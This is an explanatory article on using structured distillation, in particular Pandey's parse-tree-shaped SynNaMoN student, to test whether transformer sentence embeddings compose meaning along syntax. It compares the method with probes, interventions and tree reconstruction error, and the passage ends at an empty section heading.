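# Distilling a transformer into a structured surrogate model to test whether its internal structure is causal

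## Teachers, structured students and what "causal" can mean

Structured distillation is a method for studying how a trained neural network works internally. A researcher builds a second network, the structured student, whose architecture encodes a hypothesis about the original network, the teacher. The researcher then trains the student to imitate the teacher as closely as its architecture allows, and treats the quality of the match as evidence about the hypothesis.

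In *Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Pandey (2023) used the method to ask whether transformers build up the meaning of a sentence along its grammatical structure. The student must combine word vectors into phrase vectors, and phrase vectors into a sentence vector, in the order set by the grammar. Pandey took a good match between student and teacher as a sign that syntax is a "strong causal model" of how the teacher composes meaning. It is disputed whether such a match can support the word "causal", which covers several different claims.

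### From tokens to one vector per sentence

A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes an update for a token from the vectors at other positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, computes another from the token's own vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the rule as

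$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z_t^l$ is the vector of token $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the attention update and $m$ the MLP update. In a language model, a last step turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for each item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A ten-token sentence therefore yields ten vectors at every layer. A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents the whole sentence. To get one from BERT, an early transformer, Pandey followed common practice and took the vector of CLS, a special token that BERT adds to every input. The other four teachers in the study return a sentence vector as their output. Large language models have no such output, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, began with the vector of the period.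 In the models they studied, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the period is the first place where information about the entire sentence could collect. The idea that it does collect there is a hypothesis, supported by some earlier evidence.

### Compositionality

The principle of compositionality is the reason to expect grammatical structure in such a vector. Under this principle, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. A parse tree records how the parts combine. In "the old dog barked", one rule joins a determiner, an adjective and a noun into the noun phrase "the old dog", and another joins that noun phrase to the verb phrase "barked" to form a sentence. If the principle holds, one can work out the sentence's meaning from the bottom of the tree to the top.

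Adding up word vectors is not enough to represent a sentence. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], so the sum for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. A network that tells these sentences apart must also encode something about how the words are arranged, and a structured student is a guess at what it encodes.

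The guess about the teacher's structure has to be specific. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) stress in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the principle of compositionality is nearly empty without a specified theory of syntax, a theory of meaning and a link between the two. Each student therefore tests a particular grammar together with a particular kind of combining function, rather than compositionality in general. Pandey acknowledged that if a student fits badly, the teacher may still be compositional in a way that the chosen grammar does not capture.

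### Distillation, and fidelity against accuracy

Knowledge distillation began as a way to compress large models. The researcher feeds the same inputs to teacher and student, uses a loss function to measure how much the student differs from the teacher, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. When the target is a vector, the usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of $\lVert s(x) - t(x) \rVert^2$ over the training inputs, where $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ are the student's and the teacher's vectors for input $x$. An alternative is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths.

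When the target is a probability distribution over answers, the loss is a cross-entropy. In the version that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use, it is

$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j \log q_j$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, computed after dividing all logits by a temperature $\tau$. A higher temperature flattens both distributions, so the teacher's unlikely answers contribute more to the loss. At very high temperatures the loss behaves roughly like a squared difference between the two sets of logits, similar to the loss for vectors.

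Engineers usually distil to get a small model, and they care little how it reaches its answers. A structured student need not be small. Pandey's design at first called for about 900 modules of about a million parameters each, several times the size of BERT-base, one of its teachers. The design is useful because no word in one phrase can affect a word in another until the tree joins the two phrases. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of student more strictly. A conventional surrogate satisfies only $\hat{y}(x) \approx y(x)$, where $y$ is the teacher's output and the hat marks the student's version. A structured surrogate must also satisfy $\hat{h}(x) \approx h(x)$, where $h$ is the teacher's internal structure. A parse-tree student trained only on final embeddings has internal structure, but its loss does not compare that structure with anything inside the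 teacher.

Fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher, mistakes included, while task accuracy is how often the student is right. Only fidelity bears on how the teacher works, but it is easy to misread because accurate models agree wherever they are both right. In a hypothetical example from Stanton and colleagues, three models trained independently have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of test items, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore distil a control student from an independent teacher by the same procedure. If the control agrees with the original teacher about as well as the real student does, the agreement reflects general competence rather than special transfer from that teacher.

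They also found that high fidelity is hard to reach. On images of handwritten digits, a small network learned to copy another with the same architecture, with over 99% agreement. Agreement was far lower for ResNet-56, a larger image classifier, on a harder set of images, even though teacher and student again had the same architecture and a perfect copy was therefore possible. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of the gap to optimisation, because training did not find the parameters that would have matched. A structured student's poor fit may therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or that training failed to find a match the student was capable of.

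Accuracy is no substitute for fidelity, because a student can have either without the other. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smaller students gained up to 10% in average performance, but on mathematical reasoning the students' scores showed no statistically significant correlation with their agreement with the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, used a simplified mathematical model to study the reverse case, in which a student mimics its teacher well but misses the task because the teacher cannot represent part of it. An engineer would call that a failure, but it is a success for someone studying the teacher. The two scores do sometimes rise together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025)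 reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, though even there fidelity never reached 100%.

### What probes left open

Before Pandey, researchers mostly looked for syntax in transformers with probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or the depth of the parse tree, from the network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and identifies its main limit, which is that the probe is trained separately, after the network has produced the vectors and without regard to the network's own task. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a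 linguistic property took the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' vectors.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) later measured the gap directly, using a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the model's vectors down into features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker on held-out data, at 12.2% for features high on both lists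 and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features had some effect but were poor guides to what drove the answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in transformers that count objects in images, swapping certain middle-layer vectors changes the answer even though a probe recovers little from them. It also reports late-layer vectors that no longer affect the answer, although a probe can read the count from them accurately.

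Pandey cited this problem as a motive for distillation. A probe predicts a syntactic label from a vector, whereas the student predicts all 768 numbers of an embedding from the words and the tree. This is a more demanding test, because leftover information that happens to be in a vector can be enough for a probe to succeed but not for a student that must predict the whole vector. But the separation that Belinkov describes remains, because the student is also trained afterwards on vectors from a finished network, and nothing in the procedure disturbs the teacher's computation.

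### Interventions and the four claims

In an intervention, the experimenter runs the network, sets one internal state to a value it would not otherwise have had, lets the rest of the computation continue from there, and observes the output. McGrath and colleagues explain that causal language fits because each internal state is a variable that a known function computes from earlier ones. The network's computation graph can therefore serve as its causal graph, and an intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant.

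When McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often partly compensated. A small change in the output after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component was doing nothing.

"The structure is causal" could express any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. The example structure is the parse tree of "the old dog barked".

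1. *Description*: the structure predicts the teacher's outputs. Given the words and the tree, the student returns nearly the same sentence embedding as the teacher, including for sentences outside its training data.
2. *Representation*: the teacher's vectors have that structure. The vector for the sentence has an organisation in which "the old dog" forms a unit.
3. *Reliance*: later computation depends on that structure. If an experimenter edits the part of the vector that encodes "the old dog" so that it encodes "the young cat", the rest of the network behaves as if the sentence had been about a young cat.
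4. *Mechanism*: the teacher produces its output by the steps the student takes. It computes something equivalent to a vector for "the old dog" and then combines that with "barked".

Evidence that a structure describes a system's behaviour may not show that the system represents that structure. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology. Some animals passed a test meant to show that they grasp the relation "same or different", but later work found that some of them were responding to how varied the items in each set were. The relational account predicted these animals' choices but was wrong about what produced them. This distinction is also easy to overlook in reports on students. The student in *Latent Debate* matches up to 97% of the true-or-false decisions of LLaMA-13B, a language model. This agreement alone supports only description, even though the student takes its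 inputs from the teacher's hidden states. With sentence embeddings, the teacher's output is itself a vector, so a close fit is evidence about how that vector is organised, but not about the layers that produced it.

Another example in Vegner and colleagues' survey shows that a network can represent information without using it. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task with hidden variables and could decode those variables from its internal states. On inputs unlike the training data, the network did not use them and failed. McCoy and colleagues explicitly make no claim about mechanism. They describe the structure of a network's vectors with a formula, and compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

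Researchers disagree about how strong a claim from this list a good fit can support. Pandey treats distillability, the fidelity that a given kind of student attains on a given teacher, as a measure of whether syntax plays a causal role. McCoy and colleagues replace a transformer's vectors with a symbolic formula and argue that a good fit is informative because such a formula can express only a narrow class of functions. To test whether the teacher relies on that structure, they edit its vectors. Others hold that only interventions can establish a causal claim, in particular swapping internal states between two inputs and checking the output against a prediction. Some researchers look for the mechanism directly by rewriting the transformer as a program or as a sparser network whose steps a person can follow. Sceptics of all such substitutes worry that the fit may owe more to the student's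 flexibility than to the teacher, and that two networks may agree on every tested output while computing it in different ways.

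## Distilling a sentence embedding into a network shaped like its parse tree

Pandey presented the method in 2023 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and named the student SynNaMoN, for Syntactic Neural Module Net. It is a module network, which means that a program assembles a new network for each sentence from a fixed set of trained parts. The sentence's parse tree determines which parts the program uses and how it connects them. The design comes from research on answering questions about images, where it was meant to improve the answers.

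### Module networks

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a separate network for each question because different questions call for different steps. A parser analysed the question, and hand-written rules turned the parse into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts attention to the area above the circles, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether the overlap is empty.

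The modules learned these jobs by being trained together on images, questions and answers. A module labelled "dog" was initially no more likely to find dogs than couches. It specialised because the layouts used it whenever a question was about dogs. The label therefore indicates where a module is used, and what the module computes has to be checked separately.

On 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the module network answered 90.6% correctly, against 65.3% for an earlier kind of model and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When Andreas and colleagues removed the longest questions from the training data, the network still answered 89.7% of them correctly. The right structure helped much less with photographs, where the questions were ordinary ones rather than designed to need it. The module network alone reached 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a plain sequence model, and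 it came out ahead only when combined with a sequence model that read the whole question.

Later versions produced the layout differently. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, generated several candidate layouts from a parse and trained the system to choose among them. Cirik, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Morency (2018) mapped a phrase's parse tree directly onto modules that find the object the phrase describes in an image. In all these systems a module performs a recognisable task, such as finding or describing something, whereas each of Pandey's modules corresponds to a rule of grammar.

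Unlike older tree-shaped networks, SynNaMoN has a separate function for every rule. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, trace the older networks back to recursive networks from 2011, which applied the same function at every node of the tree. A single function may be too rigid, since building a noun phrase could require a different operation from building a sentence. In their own sentence encoder, a second network tracks the grammatical category of each phrase and adjusts the combining function to suit it. SynNaMoN's functions share no parameters, so what it learns about "the dog" doesn't help with "the old dog", which falls under a different rule, and each rule needs its own examples.

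### Building the student for one sentence

The parse trees come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. Pandey did not run a parser, so a poor fit cannot be due to parsing errors like those that affected the image systems.

For "the old dog barked", the student starts with one vector of 768 numbers per word. Each vector passes through a module for the word's part of speech (determiner, adjective, noun or verb). The module for the rule NP → DT JJ NN, which forms a noun phrase from a determiner, an adjective and a noun, takes the concatenated outputs for "the", "old" and "dog" (2,304 numbers) and returns 768 numbers. Another module turns the verb's output into a verb phrase vector. The module for S → NP VP then takes the two phrase vectors (1,536 numbers) and returns the student's estimate of the sentence embedding.

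Concatenating a module's inputs requires more parameters than summing or averaging them, but it preserves their order, so the module can treat the first input differently from the second.

Pandey compared three kinds of module. With $x$ for the inputs laid end to end, $W$ for matrices and $b$ for constant vectors that the student learns, they compute

$$\text{Linear: } Wx+b \qquad \text{Nonlin: } \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b) \qquad \text{Double: } W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

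ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The comparison was meant to show how much of the teacher's composition a student can capture using only linear steps.

The source of the word vectors at the bottom of the tree depends on the teacher. For BERT, Pandey took them from the input layer, before any attention or MLP had acted on them. For the other four teachers, he fed each word to the teacher on its own and used the output, so their students start from vectors in the same space as the target. BERT's student must also learn to map the input space to the output space, which has nothing to do with syntax, and this extra task could account for a worse score.

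End-to-end training uses the error at the top of the tree to update every module that took part. Only the top vector has a target, so the phrase vectors inside the student can take any form that reduces this error. If the modules are linear, rotating every noun-phrase vector and building the reverse rotation into the modules that receive it would leave the student's output unchanged. Training therefore does not determine a unique vector for "the old dog", even within the student.

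### Data and score

Pandey kept the experiment small because he had one graphics card with 12 GB of memory, too little for the roughly 900 modules of the first design. He restricted the data to the 16,492 trees of height 4 or 5, then to those using only the 300 most common rules. This left 273 modules and 1,494 sentences, 1,250 for training and 244 for validation. Every rule in the validation set also occurs in the training set, since the student would otherwise have to use an untrained module.

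These trees are shallow. "The old dog barked" already has height 4 if the words count as the first level, so the sentences can contain little nesting of phrases within phrases. A theory of composition by tree makes its most distinctive predictions about such nesting. Pandey suggests that modules trained on short sentences might generalise to long ones, but does not test this.

The student is also very large for its data. Its 273 modules have about a million parameters each, or some 270 million in total, while 1,250 embeddings of 768 numbers supply fewer than a million target values. A student this size could memorise its training sentences, so only the validation scores are informative. The Linear students of the GTR-T5 teachers did overfit, and Pandey reported the best validation score reached at any point in training. These scores are slightly optimistic because he used the same 244 sentences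 to choose the stopping point and to measure the result. However, he chose the learning rate from five runs on BERT alone, and better tuning might have improved the fit for every teacher.

The score divides the student's mean squared error by the average squared difference between the teacher's embeddings of different sentences. Lower is better, and a perfect copy would score 0. The division is necessary because some teachers' embeddings are more spread out than others', which would make their students' raw errors larger.

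| Teacher | Linear | Nonlin | Double | Average on sentence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.765 | 4.17 | 0.625 | not given |
| MP-Net-base | 0.606 | 0.963 | 0.538 | 63.30 |
| GTR-T5-base | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.499 | 59.40 |
| GTR-T5-large | 0.550 | 0.898 | 0.502 | 62.38 |
| GTR-T5-xl | 0.536 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 62.88 |

Pandey interprets the score as roughly the share of variance in the embeddings that the student does not explain. Under this interpretation, the best students explain half the variance, which would be respectable for so few training sentences.

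There is a less favourable reading, and it depends on the denominator. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the teacher's embeddings and $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of an embedding from $\mu$. Two embeddings drawn at random each deviate from $\mu$ independently, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t(x)-t(y)\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

A student that ignores the sentence and always returns $\mu$ has an error of $\sigma^2$, so it scores $\sigma^2/2\sigma^2 = 0.5$. If the denominator is an average over pairs of sentences, as Pandey appears to describe it, the three best students did about as well as this constant student, and all the others did worse. The unexplained share of the variance would then be twice the score, or about 100% for the GTR-T5 teachers with Double modules, 108% for MP-Net and 125% for BERT.

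The study doesn't report a score for a constant student, which would show whether the trained students learned more than the average embedding. Its wording could mean that the denominator is $\sigma^2$. But the Double scores for the GTR-T5 teachers (0.498, 0.499 and 0.502) are suspiciously close to what a student would get if it had learned little beyond that average. Until someone recomputes the baseline, these results are weak evidence that syntax describes the teachers' embeddings at all. The method could still be sound, since a student trained on more data might reach a score that no constant answer could match.

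### Linear composition and phrases that resist it

Double modules beat Linear ones for every teacher, by 7% to 18% of the Linear score. Pandey considered this a modest gain for so many extra parameters. He concluded that much composition along syntactic lines is linear, and that non-linear steps in transformers mainly do something else, perhaps handling phrases whose meaning does not follow from their parts.

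It helps to spell out what a Linear student can express. A chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, so for a given tree the whole student reduces to

$$s = M_1 w_{\text{the}} + M_2 w_{\text{old}} + M_3 w_{\text{dog}} + M_4 w_{\text{barked}} + c$$

where each $w$ is a word vector and $c$ is a constant for the tree. The matrix $M_2$ is the product of the matrices on the path from "old" up to the top of the tree. What "old" adds to the sentence depends on that path, and the nouns and verbs around it make no difference. "Old" makes the same contribution to "the old dog barked" as to "the old joke failed". If composition really were linear in this sense, no word would change what another word contributes. That is a much stronger claim than compositionality, which allows the parts to interact.

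This experiment provides only weak evidence for it. If both kinds of student are close to the constant answer, the small gap between them indicates little about the teacher. Even on the favourable reading, 1,250 sentences may be too few for the extra parameters to help, and Pandey acknowledges that Double modules might improve with more data.

We can't judge the effect of non-linearity from the Nonlin scores either. Nonlin modules end in a ReLU, so they cannot output negative numbers, but sentence embeddings normally contain many. If the teacher's value is −0.5, the closest a Nonlin student can get is 0. This probably explains why Nonlin did worst for every teacher, even though it adds a non-linearity to the Linear design. Double modules end in a linear step, so they avoid the problem.

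*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) gives better support for linear composition. It uses probes to predict a language model's vector for a phrase from its vectors for the phrase's immediate parts. For several models and phrase types, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) predicted the phrase vector fairly well. Each probe covers one step of composition and is trained directly on the phrase's vector, whereas a SynNaMoN module has to learn from an error measured at the top of the tree. The result makes linearity plausible for single phrases, but it doesn't show whether a transformer builds its representation of a sentence by chaining such steps.

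Pandey suggests that non-compositional phrases would leave even a well-trained student with some error. In "village on the river", for example, the village is beside the water, but a module trained on phrases of the form "NP on NP" would represent it as on top of the water. A transformer can learn the exception because no tree restricts which words influence one another. The student's remaining error would then be the non-compositional part of sentence meaning. If so, the error should be larger for sentences with idioms than for literal sentences of the same shape. The study did not sort its sentences this way, and the remaining error could equally come from scarce data, an unsuitable grammar or poor optimisation.

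Because a module taken out of the full student is hard to interpret, Pandey trained a separate Linear module on phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the dog". He then tested it on other pairs, with nonsense noun pairs such as "tree cow" as a control. The error was lowest for determiners, higher for quantifiers such as "several", and higher again for adjectives. This order agrees with the linguistic intuition that quantifiers fall between determiners and adjectives. The experiment is a sensible check on what such a module learns in isolation, but it doesn't show what the modules inside the sentence-level students learn.

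### Model size and task performance

The three GTR-T5 teachers share a design, which makes them useful for testing the effect of size. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, trained them to match questions with relevant passages and fixed the output at 768 numbers for every size. The base, large and xl models have 110 million, 335 million and 1.24 billion parameters. Average retrieval quality over 19 datasets rose with size, from 0.416 to 0.444 and 0.452, but size had little effect on how well the models could be distilled. The xl model scored best with every kind of module, but usually by a small margin, and the large model did slightly worse than the base model.

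Pandey had expected larger models to be more compositional. He concluded that size matters little and that something in the shared architecture or training, possibly the fixed output size, makes the GTR-T5 family distillable. He also cautioned that the large model's embeddings are unusually close together, which shrinks the denominator and can raise the score without any change in how the model composes meaning.

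The study's abstract reports that distillability broadly correlates with performance, but the table only partly supports this. BERT has the worst fit, and Pandey considered its CLS vector a poorer sentence representation than the output of models built for the purpose. Among the other four teachers, the only ones with task scores, MP-Net has the highest average score but the worst fit, which Pandey found slightly surprising. The correlation therefore rests largely on BERT, whose student also started from a different kind of word vector. Five teachers, three of them closely related, are too few to show whether composition and performance are related in general.

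### From distillability to a causal claim

The argument that a good fit implies a causal role for syntax does not depend on these numbers. Its strongest version is as follows.

1. The student can relate words to one another only through the parse tree, and it must apply the same function wherever the same rule occurs.
2. The student closely predicts the teacher's embeddings of sentences it has not seen, and clearly outperforms students with wrong trees or no tree.
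3. The new sentences combine words and rules in ways that were absent from training, so memorised sentences cannot account for the match.
4. Such a match would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the teacher's embedding depended on the words by way of the tree.
5. Therefore the parse tree is a causal model of how the teacher composes sentence meaning.

The argument is strong because the student has to reproduce the entire vector. Reusing the modules makes the test harder, because a module fitted to noun phrases in some sentences must also work for other noun phrases in other contexts. The tree-shaped student also predicts how the embedding will change when one word replaces another, such as "young" for "old". An embedding is a deterministic function of its sentence, so if those predictions hold for many replacements, the student correctly describes how changes to the input cause changes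 to the output.

Pandey's experiment does not meet the second premise. It included no control students with wrong or random trees, so we cannot tell how much of the fit is due to the syntax.

Even if a future experiment satisfied every premise, its conclusion could mean either that the embedding depends on the sentence's syntax or, more strongly, that the teacher builds phrase vectors the way the student does. A small example shows that a perfect fit can establish the weaker claim without establishing the stronger one.

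### A teacher without phrase vectors

Let each word have a vector of two numbers: old = (4, 0), dogs = (0, 4) and bark = (4, 4). Let every merge take the average of its two inputs. The correct tree for "old dogs bark" joins "old" and "dogs" first:

$$\text{old dogs} = \tfrac{(4,0)+(0,4)}{2} = (2,2), \qquad \text{old dogs bark} = \tfrac{(2,2)+(4,4)}{2} = (3,3)$$

A wrong tree that joins "dogs" and "bark" first gives (2, 4) for that pair and (3, 2) for the sentence. If the teacher's embedding is (3, 3), the student with the correct tree fits it perfectly and the one with the wrong tree has a squared error of 1. We can therefore use fidelity to tell trees apart even when the merge is simple averaging, because the result of repeated averaging depends on the grouping.

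Pandey (2023) used the same operation to make embeddings in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis that also contains the SynNaMoN study. He averaged BERT's word vectors up the parse tree instead of all at once. The average distance between captions with the same words in a different arrangement, such as "mug in grass" and "grass in mug", rose from 2.14 to 3.21. But agreement with a standard benchmark of sentence similarity fell from 0.476 to 0.302. Building the tree into a vector makes different structures easier to separate, but it can still represent meaning less well.

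Now consider a teacher that never forms a vector for "old dogs". It multiplies the three word vectors by fixed weights and adds them in one step:

$$\tfrac14(4,0)+\tfrac14(0,4)+\tfrac12(4,4) = (3,3)$$

This flat teacher gives the same embedding as the tree for any words placed in the same three positions. A student with the correct tree fits the teacher perfectly, but the phrase vector (2, 2) exists only in the student, so no one can edit it in the teacher.

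A defender of the causal claim can reasonably reply that the flat teacher's weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ match the tree for "old dogs bark" but not the tree for "dogs bark loudly", in which "bark" and "loudly" join first. With loudly = (0, 8), the second tree gives (1, 5), while the flat teacher gives (1, 6) unless its weights change to ½, ¼ and ¼. When pairs are averaged repeatedly, a word's weight halves with each merge between it and the top of the tree. To set the right weights for varied sentences, the flat teacher must therefore be sensitive to how deeply each word is embedded, and so to syntax or a reliable proxy for it.

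The reply is right, and it supports the weaker claim. A perfect fit over many different structures would show that the teacher's embedding depends on syntactic information. The strength of this result depends on the range of sentences. For a few short patterns, a teacher could use a table that assigns one set of weights to adjective-noun-verb and another to noun-verb-adverb, without grouping words into phrases. As sentences get longer and more deeply nested, the number of patterns quickly becomes too large for any table, and something closer to a real analysis of structure becomes the more likely explanation. Pandey's trees are shallow, so they are closer to the case that a table could handle.

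The stronger claim remains unsupported, and the problem isn't limited to simple averaging. A Linear student's formula expands into a flat sum with one matrix per word, so a flat model could compute the same result without phrase vectors, provided it chose each word's matrix according to the word's place in the tree. Two of Pandey's conclusions are therefore in tension, because the more linear the composition is, the less a good fit can show about whether the teacher builds phrases.

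Some of the actual teachers end with a flat step. According to Ni and colleagues, the GTR-T5 models average the last-layer vectors of all tokens, with equal weight for each, to produce their output. Such a network could give the tree's answer to "old dogs bark" if its earlier layers changed the three word vectors to (3, 0), (0, 3) and (6, 6), whose plain average is (3, 3). Attention would have to scale each word according to its place in the sentence, and no vector would stand for "old dogs". The earlier layers might instead build phrase vectors, for instance by collecting information about "old" at the position of "dogs". Both routes end in the same embedding, so training a student only on that embedding can't distinguish them.

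Pandey acknowledges in the thesis that a successful distillation "does not necessarily prove" that the teacher implements such structures internally. He proposed looking for them in the teacher's attention. If the teacher combines words according to the parse tree, information should move between words in the same clause before it moves between distant words. He built a tool that draws the strongest attention links layer by layer to show which words feed into which, but he did not measure how often the links agreed with the parse.

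## Other measures of how well a tree explains a transformer

To score a teacher with SynNaMoN, Pandey had to choose a tree, the vectors at its leaves and the kind of function for each merge. Each choice can change the fit even though the teacher stays the same. Four other measures test how closely a tree-shaped computation approximates a network's vectors, but make these choices differently. For three of them, there is also evidence on whether networks with more tree-like vectors perform better on new combinations of familiar parts.

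### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, put the idea in a general form. The researcher needs a set of inputs, the network's representation $f(x)$ of each input, and a known tree $d$ for each, such as ((red, circle), (blue, triangle)). The researcher also picks a composition function, written $*$, and a distance $\delta$. The student $\hat f$ has one adjustable vector $\eta_i$ for every basic part and builds everything else by merging:

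$$\hat f(d_i) = \eta_i, \qquad \hat f(\langle d, d'\rangle) = \hat f(d) * \hat f(d')$$

An optimiser finds the part vectors that bring the student closest to the network. The distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f(d_i)\big)$$

SynNaMoN takes its word vectors from the teacher and learns how to merge them, whereas the simplest version of Andreas's student learns the word vectors and merges them by addition.

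The error depends heavily on the composition function. Suppose a network represents "red square" as 2, "red circle" as 4, "blue square" as 3 and "blue circle" as 6. If the composition function is multiplication, the values red = 2, blue = 3, square = 1 and circle = 2 reproduce all four numbers, so the error is zero and the network counts as perfectly compositional. If the function is addition, the best least-squares fit misses each number by 0.25.

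Andreas proves that the measure is uninformative if the function is unrestricted. If every input has its own tree, some function always gives zero error, because it can look up the right answer for each pair of parts. The student therefore has to be too simple to do this, or the researcher has to score it on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Andreas fits and scores on the same data, so he relies on simplicity, whereas Pandey relies on held-out sentences.

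A low error can also mean that the representations contain very little. A network that gives every input the same vector has zero error under addition and cosine distance, since the student can copy it by using that vector for every part. Andreas saw something like this in an image classifier. The error was low at the start of training, when the network barely distinguished its inputs, then rose and later fell. Some vectors are also easy to break into parts in almost any way, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. The random attributes act as a control student, so a ratio near 1 would mean that the real structure explains no more than an arbitrary one.

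Andreas did not apply the measure to transformers, but one of his experiments is relevant to Pandey's suggestion that a student's leftover error marks phrases whose meaning does not follow from their parts. He trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, with addition as the composition function, and compared the error for each noun pair with people's ratings of how compositional the pair is. Pairs rated more compositional tended to have lower errors ($\rho = -0.34$), as expected if Pandey is right. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

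### Predicting a phrase from its two parts

The result did not hold up well in transformers. Liu and Neubig, in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, split each in two according to its parse, and fed the phrase and both parts to a language model separately. With $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ for the vectors of the two parts, the affine probe from the previous section is

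$$\hat r(x) = \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta$$

In their example for BERT, the two weights are single numbers, 12 for the left part and 20 for the right, so the probe scales each vector uniformly and adds a constant vector $\beta$.

Raw scores are misleading because many language models produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, just adding the vectors of the two parts gives a cosine similarity of 0.999. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the prediction's distance from the correct phrase vector by its distance from the vector of a random phrase, so that 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than chance. They used either the CLS vector or the average over all tokens, and compared the affine probe with a small neural network and two trivial rules that copy the vector of one part.

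| Model and vector | Copy left part | Copy right part | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, CLS | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BERT, average | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

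Copying the right part's vector does nearly as well as the affine probe in most rows and better in one, probably because the right part often contains most of the phrase's words. For example, one sentence in the data splits into "draperies" and "could be designed to serve structural purposes", and it would be surprising if a model gave the second part a very different vector from the whole sentence. With averaged vectors, longer phrases were much easier to predict ($\rho$ between 0.71 and 0.79), which fits this explanation. Much of what looks like composition may therefore just be overlap between the phrase and its right part. Combining both parts helps most clearly for the GPT-2 averages.

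To compare models with human judgement, Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, and had three people rate about a thousand phrases. The matching matters because people in earlier collections rated common phrases as more compositional, so a model that only tracked frequency would seem to agree with them. Andreas used one of those collections, a set of noun pairs, so his correlation may partly reflect frequency. With the matched phrases, the correlation between a phrase's predictability and its human rating was 0.19 for RoBERTa's CLS vector, the highest of the eight, and close to zero for five of the others.

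Liu and Neubig also checked which part of a phrase its vector was closer to, and most models agreed with people less than half the time. For example, people consider "noble gas" a kind of gas, but RoBERTa's vector for it was closer to "noble". This weakens Pandey's interpretation of the leftover error because, at least in these models, phrases that are hard to predict from their parts are often not idioms, and many idioms are easy to predict.

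### Deriving the tree from the transformer

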